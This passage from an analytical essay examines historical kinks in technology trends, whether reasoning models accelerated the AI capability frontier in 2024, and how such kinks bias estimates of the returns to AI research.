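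Nordhaus looked for changes of pace by fitting a line to the logarithm of cost and letting its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. His rates are logarithmic, so a decline of 69% a year means the cost halves each year.

| Period | Decline in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
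| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| After 1995 | 61% | 1.1 years |

In Nordhaus's data, only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically significant. The first coincides with a change of paradigm, as electronic machines with vacuum tubes replaced mechanical and electromechanical calculators. Transistor machines enter the data in 1956, but the pace of progress hardly changed. Microprocessors enter in 1971, and progress over the next decade was the slowest since the war. Nordhaus does not explain this slowdown.

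The regression finds no transistor kink, but it could easily miss a moderate one at the moment when transistor machines took the lead. The standard error on the 1955 change is about 11 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a slope ratio of up to about 1.4. The regression also covers all the machines in the sample instead of only the best at each date, and it lets the slope change only at ten-year intervals.

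The acceleration of 1985 is harder to fit into the envelope picture, because microprocessors were already 14 years old and Nordhaus attributes the gains from about the mid-1970s to the mid-2000s to improvements in one underlying technology. A shift between types of machine may explain it. The median computer of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, but computing power cost about a twelfth as much, which suggests that cheap small machines were replacing large ones in the sample. If so, part of the bend reflects slow adoption of microprocessors rather than a sudden change at the frontier.

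Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the record to 2022 using the prices of chips instead of whole computers. Their figures, converted to the type of rate Nordhaus used, show that the cost of computing on central processors, the general-purpose chips in most computers, fell by about 45% a year in 2000–2005, 21% in 2005–2015 and only 3% in 2015–2022. This incumbent technology was approaching its physical limits. The cost of computing on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, still fell by about 19% a year in the last period.

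Whether computing as a whole slowed down depends on how much of it had moved to graphics processors. Coyle and Hampton lacked data on this, so they tried several assumptions. If graphics processors made up 1% of use in 2006 and their share grew by 30% a year, the combined cost fell by 21% a year before 2015 and 19% a year after. The trend would look almost unbroken, even though the old technology had nearly stopped improving. If the share grew by only 10% a year, the decline slowed from 21% to 4% a year. A succession can keep an old trend going without producing an upward kink, at least in an average over users.

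### Can S-curves say what comes next?

Skeptics of continued AI progress often point out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees but argues that this doesn't help predict when progress will slow. He gives examples of forecasters who expected trends to level off too early. UN demographers repeatedly made this mistake with falling birth rates, as did energy forecasters with the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team at Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons, and the next model beat their forecast.

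Alexander thinks a forecaster should use knowledge of the underlying process where there is any. Without it, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has already lasted. Under a common version of the rule, the chance that a trend which has lasted a years will last at least s more is

a / (a + s)

If the present era of AI progress began in 2019, the trend was seven years old when he wrote, with an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

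Critics object that the formula assumes the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, which the essay gives no evidence for. Its estimates may therefore look more precise than they are. Critics also dispute the more general claim that new S-curves will keep a trend going, because a chain of S-curves can contain flat stretches of any length and the claim gives no way to predict when the next successor will arrive. AI went through "winters" in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed. Defenders of extrapolation reply that these winters are hard to see in a chart of computer chess performance, so a slump in a field need not show up in its results.

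The historical record favors the critics on timing. In AI Impacts' 11 series, progress took up about 55% of the years and plateaus 45%. The series overstate how common plateaus are, because AI Impacts assembled them as examples of progress stopping, but they show that long gaps between successors do happen. Alexander's own example, airspeed, ends in a plateau, which he attributes partly to a lack of economic and political will to develop a better engine.

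But the same records are little help in predicting a plateau from the shape of a curve. In the more favourable of Coyle and Hampton's cases, graphics processors kept progress in computing on trend while central processors were slowing. For land speed in 1962, the useful information was the runner-up's performance, which a chart of records leaves out. Sood and colleagues argue that their model could have warned Sony about liquid-crystal monitors while the company was still investing in cathode-ray tubes, but they tested the model's forecasts of performance, not of when one technology would pass another.

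### How large past kinks were

Slope ratios vary widely among the accelerations with usable numbers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that growth in the airspeed record rose from 16 to 129 mph a year with the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft.

| Acceleration | Pace before | Pace after | Slope ratio | New paradigm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
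| Land speed, 1963 | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 | Yes, pistons to jets |
| Cost of computing, 1945 | 0.6% a year | 45% a year | About 75 | Yes, mechanical to electronic |
| Airspeed, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 | No, jets already held the record |
| Cost of computing, 1985 | 22% a year | 74% a year | 3.4 | No, microprocessors were 14 years old |
| Monitors, 1996–2001 | 10% a year | 15% a year | 1.5 | Yes, tubes to liquid crystals |

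The monitor figures are Sood and colleagues' average growth rates for each technology, not slopes at the crossover, and speeds and percentages are different scales. The two largest ratios are the least stable. The denominator of the computing ratio is a growth rate that Nordhaus could not distinguish from zero. If the true rate before 1945 was 2.6% a year, near the top of its margin of error, the ratio falls to 17. The land-speed ratio depends on a few years of rapid gains. From 1963 to 1997, when it reached 763 mph, the record rose by only about 10 mph a year, or six times the old pace.

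These ratios have no typical size, but the two largest both follow a period of almost no progress, as the formula for two logistic curves would predict. Cathode-ray tubes were still improving when liquid crystals passed them, and the pace of improvement changed only slightly. This single case is only weak evidence that a kink will be mild when the incumbent is still improving.

Two of the five accelerations happened without what people would usually call a change of paradigm. The airspeed record would fit if supersonic aircraft counted as a paradigm of their own, but counting every sharp acceleration as a new paradigm would make the envelope picture impossible to disprove. Testing it requires identifying the successor independently of the bend, ideally from its performance before it took the lead.

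## Did reasoning models put a kink in the AI frontier in 2024?

The AI frontier began to rise roughly twice as fast during 2024. The first reasoning models, released that September, explain part of the speed-up, since they lifted the frontier by several points at once and then kept it rising quickly. But non-reasoning models had already started to improve faster that spring, so the record does not look like a clean crossover between two independent curves.

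### What changed in 2024

Before 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text and then tuning them to follow instructions. Reasoning models get a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. These models write out long reasoning, so each answer takes more computing power. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

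The label "reasoning model" covers several changes. Epoch AI treats heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and extra computing power per answer as correlated, but a model can have one without the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, answered without long reasoning, but it was so good at software engineering that some observers suspected Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on code.

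### Epoch AI's test

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the fullest test of the acceleration. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits. Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five accelerated smoothly, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

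Flexible curves can fit past data well whether or not they describe the underlying process, so Epoch AI ranked the candidate curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, predicted the results of the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It tested how stable the ranking was by leaving out single models or blocks of days. A curve counted among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only the main numbered releases of three leading developers, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

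On three of the four measures, the pair of independent lines did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at WeirdML's conditions, which allow models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, converts the scores into hours of human work and finds that these doubled about every 4.8 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Its figures imply a doubling every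 3.8 months up to and including o1-preview and every 6.4 months after it, so any lift from reasoning models was a single step rather than a faster trend.

The pair of lines has one advantage over the alternatives: it uses Epoch AI's classification of each model by type, and Epoch AI chose those types after reasoning models had proved successful. Its good forecasts show that the reasoning label is associated with faster progress, but not which of the changes behind the label caused it.

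### Why the published figures differ

Epoch AI and METR have published several estimates of the acceleration, which differ in size and date.

| Measure | Type of fit | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Two joined lines | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.9 | April 2024 |
| ECI | One line per model type | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 | September 2024, by definition |
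| METR time horizon | Two joined lines | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |
| METR time horizon | Since 2024 against the whole record | Doubles every 196 days | Doubles every 89 days | 2.2 | January 2024, by choice |

Both estimates with joined lines come from an Epoch AI analysis of data up to December 2025. For the ECI, Epoch took the 17 models that had set a record since December 2021 and tried 5,000 possible dates for a single bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The evidence moderately favored a bent line over a straight one (Bayes factor 5.7), and the 90% interval for the slope ratio was 1.3 to 3.1.

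The second row uses Epoch AI's data from September 2026, which start in 2023. The older data give a faster pace before the break because they start earlier. They show the frontier rising from 109 to 126 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, then gaining less than one point in the next 11 months. The scores from 2021 and 2022 are very uncertain, but if they are right, the stall after GPT-4 was unusual and the pace since 2024 is close to a return to normal.

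METR (2026) found the 89-day time-horizon doubling time with its larger task suite, while the older suite gave 109 days. The 40% acceleration in the table also comes from older data. The 196-day figure covers the whole record from 2019, including the fast recent years, so the speedup in 2024 was larger than the factor of 2.2 between 196 and 89 days.

The flat stretch in difficulty that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a poor explanation of the acceleration, even though the best models' horizons passed through it in 2023 and 2024. The same reanalysis also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, those abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's method seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch because it assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length.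 The flat stretch is still a reason to doubt the literal minutes for models of the GPT-4 era.

### Does the record look like a crossover?

The most obvious difficulty is the date of the break, because reasoning models could not have bent the public frontier before one was released. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends three weeks before the first reasoning model came out. Other fits to METR's data put the break as early as February 2024.

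However, joined lines are a poor tool for dating a break that includes a jump in level. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, with the reasoning line on top. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A fit that forbids jumps has to start its steep segment early to reach the level of the new models, so it would show a jump and a steeper slope in September as a bend in the spring.

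This can't be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models did speed up in the spring. Epoch AI's line for them runs through ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, it would rise 10.8 points a year. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, barely above GPT-4's 126.2, and a year later GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. The reasoning line is only about 1.3 times as steep as this last year of the old paradigm.

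In a pure crossover, the incumbent's curve should continue without a bend, but the curve for non-reasoning models bent about six months before reasoning models appeared. METR's older data show the same bend, with the time horizon rising from 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. If Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on code, the new paradigm began before its official start, and some of its early models are wrongly classed as non-reasoning. Otherwise, non-reasoning models recovered from the stall after GPT-4 without the new paradigm. Public data can't show which happened.

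A pure crossover also produces no jump in level, but o1-mini beat the previous ECI record by 6.6 points, and o1 added another 6.0 in December. No later record up to June 2026 added more than 3.2. These two jumps don't account for the steeper slope, since the frontier kept rising by 13.4 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI may have caused the jumps by keeping the method private until it was well ahead.

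METR's record looks more like a crossover, with the lead changing hands much as it did between liquid-crystal and cathode-ray monitors. At release, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, hardly longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without long reasoning, reached 30 minutes in October, and o1 put reasoning models back in the lead in December with 39 minutes. The error bars are wide enough to make the order uncertain.

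It is not even certain that the frontier has a corner. In Epoch AI's forecasting test, smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the bent line, and Epoch's earlier analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. A few dozen models are too few to distinguish a sharp corner in September 2024 from a gentle bend spread over that year.

The speed-up may also be narrower than a general index suggests. The three measures that accelerated all lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Gains in these areas fit the view that reasoning training caused the acceleration, but they are weak evidence about the frontier of AI ability in general. In METR's November 2026 tests, according to Newsroom America, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

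### A temporary boost from a low base

In a rival account, the acceleration is real but will end soon. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers could scale up reinforcement learning very fast in 2024 and 2025 because they had spent so little on it before. Once it takes a large share of the training budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and progress should return to its older pace. The essay predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027.

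Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning 0.1. Two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning take it to 10 units and raise the total by only about a tenth. A third nearly doubles the total to 200, and a fourth takes it to 1,100. If spending on reinforcement learning had been growing a hundredfold a year and then had to slow to fourfold, the growth rate of the whole budget, a score that rises with the logarithm of that spending would improve at 30% of its former pace. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would raise the total cost about a millionfold.

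A temporary boost would still leave a lasting gain. By the essay's calculation, if time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, instead of every 7, they end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That gain equals two years of progress at the old pace, and it came without faster growth in computing costs.

This account is compatible with a crossover, since it describes a successor on the steep part of its S-curve and explains why it is steep. It implies a different duration for the new slope than a simple extrapolation does. It also affects estimates of the returns parameter, because rapid growth in a neglected input can be mistaken for high returns to research.

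A commenter on the essay saw the predicted slowdown in METR's stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. That length was nearly flat after GPT-4, rose steeply while reinforcement learning scaled up, and seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. There is no such slowdown in the length they complete 50% of the time, and METR describes the two trends as very similar. The essay's author wanted more data before calling the slowdown a change of trend.

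A related argument is that the gains come from spending more on each answer, and that this spending cannot keep growing for long either. But extra spending does little for older models. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of about 10 minutes however much text it is allowed to generate, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. So training must have improved what models can do with the extra computing power.

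### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed a different structure. They argue that reasoning does not replace pretraining but multiplies its results. In their model the time horizon at date t is

H(t) = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · Q(t))

B is the base model's ability and Q is the quality of its reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much B and Q contribute. The Q term is zero for a model without reasoning training.

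This structure explains the level jump better than a pure crossover does. When developers first add reasoning to a base model, the horizon is at once multiplied by 1 + γ₂Q. Its growth rate changes from B′/B to

B′/B + γ₂Q′ / (1 + γ₂Q)

which is higher as long as reasoning is still improving. The frontier therefore jumps and steepens at the same moment, as Epoch AI's two lines do. The old paradigm also keeps contributing after the break, whereas in a crossover it drops out of the frontier.

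Ge and colleagues use the model to argue that growth will level off. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints first grows exponentially, then more slowly as it passes each midpoint, and finally stops growing. A product's growth rate is the sum of its parts' growth rates, and a logistic curve's growth rate always falls. The frontier's growth therefore slows with existing parts, and only a new part can speed it up, as reasoning did in 2024. They accept that their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of that size arrives, which they cannot determine from the data.

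The fit used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting AI models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It put the midpoint of the base curve at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. A single S-curve fitted to the same horizons had its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed when the fit was made.

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, and the best models of June 2025 had horizons of about an hour and a half, so the implied ceiling was around three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, had a measured horizon of nearly five hours on the same task suite. In February 2026, the month of the preprint, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who had expected 24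 hours by the end of the year, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because few tasks are that long and the human times for many of those are guesses. Even so, it is hard to believe the error is large enough to put the true horizon below three hours.

The two-part model is harder to refute because its forecast diverges from METR's exponential only after about July 2026. If the base curve has levelled off by then, the formula implies that the horizon can double at most once more after June. METR found in its November update that performance on checkable tasks was still growing exponentially. This counts against a plateau, but only five months had passed since the predicted midpoint.

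METR objects to logistic fits in general because data from the early part of an S-curve barely constrain its ceiling, and tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The paper's own fits illustrate the problem, placing the slowdown a year apart even though they use the same 15 models. Ge and colleagues concede that they tested their curves on the data they had fitted them to, that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated its assumption that reasoning multiplies base ability. They also measured errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the few longest horizons and puts METR's line, fitted to logarithms, at a disadvantage. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the argument but presents it as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile. That more modest claim still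 stands, as does the idea that reasoning multiplies base ability, which does not depend on the failed forecast.

### Where the trend stands in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the ECI frontier was still close to the line Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models up to June. Extended to 22 October, the line reaches 167.2 points, with a 90% prediction interval from 163.7 to 173.1. Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Lee's score for Fable 5.1 is two points lower, at 164, so a gap of a point or two from the line means little.

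A slowdown could be starting within that margin. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line in April, and October's leading models were on it or slightly below, so the frontier gained perhaps 5 points in six months, compared with 7 for the line. Two noisy readings are too few to support the low-base account, and by November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top two places.

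These scores show no sign of a second upward break either, although METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The gains also remain uneven. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

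## How does a kink bias an estimate of the returns parameter?

The usual estimate of the returns parameter is too high in the years just after a kink and too low late in a paradigm's life. Either error can push the estimate across the threshold of 1 even though the true value hasn't changed. The choice of years can therefore determine whether a forecaster expects automated research to speed up or slow down.

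### The error in the simple ratio

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the ratio of efficiency growth, g, to research-input growth, g_E, the naive estimate of r and recommend it only for rough calculations. Its error follows from the law of motion, g = δ·E^λ·A^(−β). If research productivity δ can change, the equation for changes in the growth rate gains one term:

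(dg/dt)/g = g_δ + λ·g_E − β·g

where g_δ is the growth rate of δ. Dividing by β·g_E and rearranging gives

g/g_E = r + [g_δ − (dg/dt)/g] / (β·g_E)

The left side is the estimate, and the second term on the right is its error. The error disappears if δ is constant and efficiency grows at a steady rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves that the ratio is correct over a period when research and technology both grow at constant rates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the same condition and argue that past algorithmic progress has been smooth enough to make the ratio a reasonable benchmark. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume constant software progress because they lack detailed data, but warn that reasoning models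 may have marked an acceleration.

Over a window of T years, the average error depends only on the values at its two ends:

estimate = r + [ln(δ₁/δ₀) − ln(g₁/g₀)] / (β·g_E·T)

Here 0 is the start of the window and 1 is the end. The denominator grows with the length of the window, so a single event matters less in a longer window.

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, so the true r is 0.8. Research input grows by 0.5 log units a year, or about 65% (one log unit is growth by a factor of 2.72). On the steady path, efficiency grows by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 log units a year, or about 49%. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth then gives the true r, since 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

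### When research becomes more productive

At a clean crossover, the successor is exactly as good as the incumbent, so A does not jump. E does not jump either, because the number of researchers does not change overnight. If the exponents stay the same, the sudden increase in g must come from δ rising by the slope ratio.

Suppose the slope ratio is 2.5. Growth jumps from 0.4 to 1.0 log units a year, then declines as the easier improvements run out. Solving the law of motion gives the growth rate t years after the break:

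g(t) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6·e^(−0.25t))

Growth falls to 0.63 after two years, 0.48 after five and 0.42 after ten. In the first two years, efficiency rises by 1.54 log units while research input rises by 1.0, so the simple ratio gives r = 1.54. If the window also includes the four steady years before the break, efficiency rises by 3.14 log units and input by 3.0, which gives r = 1.05. Both estimates are above 1, although the true r was 0.8 throughout.

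The error takes a long time to fade. The ratio for a single moment stays above 1 until 4.4 years after the break, and an average that starts at the break stays above 1 for more than 14 years. How fast the error fades depends on the size of the exponents as well as their ratio. With λ = 2 and β = 2.5, r is still 0.8, but the first two years give an estimate of 1.13 instead of 1.54. Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio approaches the true value of r as λ becomes large, provided research input keeps rising. Without a precise value of λ for AI research, nobody knows how long to wait after a crossover before trusting the ratio.

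Research input may also grow faster after the break, as money flows into the successor. If input growth rises from 0.5 to 0.8 log units a year, the first two years give an estimate of 1.07. But an analyst who divides the new growth of efficiency by the old growth of input gets 1.71. Such mismatches happen because data are scarce. Tadepalli acknowledges that the labour and efficiency figures in his own calculation cover different periods.

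A one-time rise in δ makes efficiency permanently higher, but it does not make growth permanently faster. Once growth has settled, the law of motion can be solved for A:

A = (δ·E^λ / g)^(1/β)

The steady growth rate is the same before and after a k-fold rise in δ, so the rise permanently adds ln(k)/β to ln A. In the example, this gain is ln(2.5)/0.625 = 1.47 log units, which makes efficiency 4.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. That equals 3.7 years of progress at the old pace. About half of the gain arrives in the first two years, when the ratio is most misleading.

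### When efficiency or r itself changes

A new paradigm may instead raise A suddenly and leave δ unchanged, as when researchers import a method that another field has already developed. Further improvements are then as hard to find as they would have been at that higher level of efficiency under the old paradigm, so growth falls after the jump. In the example, if A doubles overnight, growth drops from 0.4 to 0.26 log units a year and then slowly recovers.

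The jump in efficiency, A, has no lasting effect. On the steady path, A depends on δ and E, neither of which has changed, so it drifts back toward the path it was already on. If the jump doubles A, that doubling comes sooner than it otherwise would have, and A grows more slowly afterwards.

A windfall can bias the estimate up or down. The estimate is 0.56 using only the two years after the doubling, and 0.95 using a window that also includes the doubling and the four years before it. An analyst whose data starts the day after a big release would therefore draw a different conclusion from one whose data starts the day before.

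A new paradigm usually opens up new things to try, so in the law it raises δ as well as A. If A rises m-fold and δ rises k-fold, growth changes by a factor of k·m^(−β). When A doubles in the example, δ must rise by 54% to keep growth the same. In 2024, measured AI performance jumped and then rose more steeply. If the jump was real, this would require δ to rise by more than the ratio of the new slope to the old. But if OpenAI had kept its progress private for a while, A was already higher inside the company, and the measured jump is little evidence of how hard the next improvement was to find.

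The new paradigm may also change r itself. Suppose its ideas run out more slowly, so that β falls from 0.625 to 0.4 and r rises to 1.25. To isolate this effect, let δ adjust so that growth does not jump at the break. Growth then climbs slowly from 0.4 toward a new steady rate of 0.625 log units a year, so an estimate from the first two years is only 0.87. The ratio at a single moment does not pass 1 until 3.2 years after the break.

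So over the first two years, the simple ratio ranks the two cases in the wrong order. It gives 1.54 where r is still 0.8, and 0.87 where r has risen to 1.25. Whether the growth rate rises or falls after the break is more informative than how high it is, at least while research input grows steadily. After a rise in δ, the growth rate jumps and then falls, whereas after a rise in r it starts near its old level and keeps rising. A real paradigm could change both δ and r at once, and two years of noisy data would rarely separate the two effects.

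### Ageing paradigms

The opposite bias appears as a paradigm ages. Suppose δ falls by 0.1 log units a year, or about 10%. Growth settles where the two sides of the law balance:

0.25 − 0.1 = 0.625·g

This gives g = 0.24 and an estimate of 0.48. Longer windows do not help, because δ keeps falling throughout the decline. The true value is 0.8 in every case, but the estimate is 0.48 here and was 1.05 and 1.54 after a rise in δ.

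Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which an area of progress can run out. The first is a low ceiling: if a piece of code already runs at half the speed that the hardware allows, nobody can do more than double it. The other is a bottleneck. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If each process accounts for half the cost, even an unlimited improvement in one only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use both mechanisms to explain how AI assistance could produce a temporary "growth spurt", but neither mechanism depends on AI doing the research. Human researchers who had used up the easy gains in one part of a paradigm would see the same slowdown.

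If ageing lowers δ by 0.1 log units a year, a crossover that raises it 2.5-fold every 9.2 years is just enough to restore it. Growth then falls from 0.72 log units a year just after each crossover to 0.29 just before the next. An analyst with two years of data would get estimates anywhere from 1.15 to 0.60. Over a whole cycle, both δ and g return to where they started, so the two terms in the error cancel and the estimate is exactly 0.8.

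This suggests that the window should start and end at the same stage of a paradigm's life, for instance from one crossover to the next. If it begins in the slow last years of one paradigm and ends in the fast first years of another, the estimate of r will be too high, however carefully the analyst measures both growth rates. The rule is hard to apply to AI because the dates and even the number of past crossovers depend on what counts as a new paradigm.

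### Research that counts before it shows

The examples so far assume that all measured research goes into the frontier technology, but before a crossover some of it goes into the successor. The salaries and experiments of researchers working on the successor count as research input, but their results do not move the frontier until the successor takes the lead. The input therefore appears in the data years before the output.

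Research on future successors biases the estimate only when its share of all research changes. If the share stays at a fifth, research on the incumbent is smaller than the total but grows at the same rate. Suppose instead that the successor's share rises from zero to half over the four years before the crossover, while total research grows by 0.5 log units a year and research on the incumbent by a steady 0.33. The frontier slows, and data from those four years give an estimate of 0.70 although the true r is 0.8.

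After the crossover, the bias reverses. By then the incumbent's growth has slowed to 0.32 log units a year, and half of all research is on the successor. If δ is 2.5 times as high for the successor, growth jumps to 0.80. If the other half of the researchers then move over within two years, research on the successor grows by 0.85 log units a year, but an analyst who looks at total research sees growth of only 0.5. The estimate for those two years is 1.51, compared with 1.33 if the split had stayed at half and half, because the analyst mistakes the reallocation of existing researchers for higher returns to research.

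Counting only research on the successor can create the opposite problem. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures of input often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a small base. Suppose the number of people who label their work with the new paradigm's name triples every year, while the research that drives the frontier still grows by 0.5 log units a year. Dividing efficiency growth in the first two years by this headcount growth gives an estimate of 0.70 instead of 1.54. Many of those people may already have been doing similar work under another name.

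Research in neighbouring fields may not appear in the count. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network. They are common in language models, but the idea owes much to computer vision. A count of papers on language would miss that work, as would a count of staff at AI companies. The jet cars of the 1960s are an extreme case, since the aviation industry had already developed their engines.

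The direction of this error depends on how fast the missing research was growing. If research in universities grew more slowly than research at AI companies, leaving it out makes input growth look too fast and the estimate of r too low, which is the effect Ho and Whitfill expect. But if a neighbouring field grew rapidly and its results crossed over, leaving that field out makes the estimate too high. A longer window does not remove either error, because the missing input is still not in the data.

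### What a regression does with a kink

With more data, an analyst can estimate λ and β separately. The logarithm of the law of motion is a linear equation:

ln g = ln δ − β·ln A + λ·ln E

Erdil and colleagues show that an approximate version of this equation can be fitted by ordinary linear regression, with ln δ as the constant. If δ changes, the change can only show up in the estimates of the two exponents or in the residuals.

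Ageing mainly raises the estimate of β. Suppose δ falls in proportion to A^(−φ) as progress uses up the paradigm's ideas. The coefficient on ln A in the equation then becomes −(β + φ). In the ageing example, δ falls by 0.1 log units a year while efficiency rises by 0.24, so φ is 0.42. The regression gives β = 1.04 and λ = 0.5, so r = 0.48. The result is usually similar if δ simply falls over time. Efficiency accumulates gradually, so it is more closely correlated with time than research input is, and its coefficient picks up most of the decline in δ.

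A crossover tends to push λ up, because growth speeds up at a time when research input is also higher. For example, suppose the data consist of one reading from the middle of each of the six years around the break, four before and two after. With β held at its true value of 0.625, the regression gives λ = 0.92 instead of 0.5, and r = 1.47. Researchers appear to duplicate hardly any of one another's work, when in fact the new paradigm has made all of their work more productive.

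The result is even worse if the regression estimates both exponents from those six readings, giving β = −0.61 and λ = −0.34. These values would mean that progress gets easier as efficiency rises and harder as more people join. They arise because the two fastest years are also the two with the highest efficiency. On the steady path, ln A and ln E move in perfect proportion, so the data can identify only the ratio of the two exponents. The kink breaks that proportion and so provides nearly all of the information that separates the exponents, but that information is misleading because the change came from δ.

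Real series often have the same weakness. In data for the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and the number of researchers. They estimate that this reduces 67 annual observations to the equivalent of about three for telling λ and β apart. With so few effective observations, one unusual episode can determine the result.

Solving the law exactly does not fix the problem either. With δ constant, the quantity A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, after an allowance for duplicated work. If λ is known, three readings of efficiency at times 0, 1 and 2 are enough to find β:

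[(A₂/A₀)^β − 1] / [(A₁/A₀)^β − 1] = S₂/S₁

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of E^λ over time from the first reading to the second and third. This works even when growth is far from steady. Three readings taken after the break recover β = 0.625, and therefore r = 0.8. But with readings four years before the break, at the break and two years after it, the same equation gives a β of about 0.04 and an r of about 12.5. The exact solution is more fragile than the simple ratio here, since it treats the whole speed-up as evidence that ideas hardly get harder to find.

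Statistical models can allow for sudden changes, such as the sharp improvement in the chess program Stockfish when its developers added a neural network in 2020. Erdil and colleagues analyze Stockfish with a model that includes random jumps in efficiency. The simple ratio gives 2.4 and the fitted model gives 0.83, although other departures from steady growth may explain part of the difference. However, random jumps in A differ from a lasting change in δ, which affects every later year.

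The direct remedy is to let the constant take one value before the break and another after it. In the noiseless example, this recovers both exponents exactly. With real data, it requires knowing when the break occurred, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend in its index is about 17 months wide. It also requires enough observations after the break to distinguish a higher δ from a higher r. An analyst who adds a separate constant for every acceleration will attribute all of them to new paradigms, including any in which the returns to research rose.

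### Which r is wanted?

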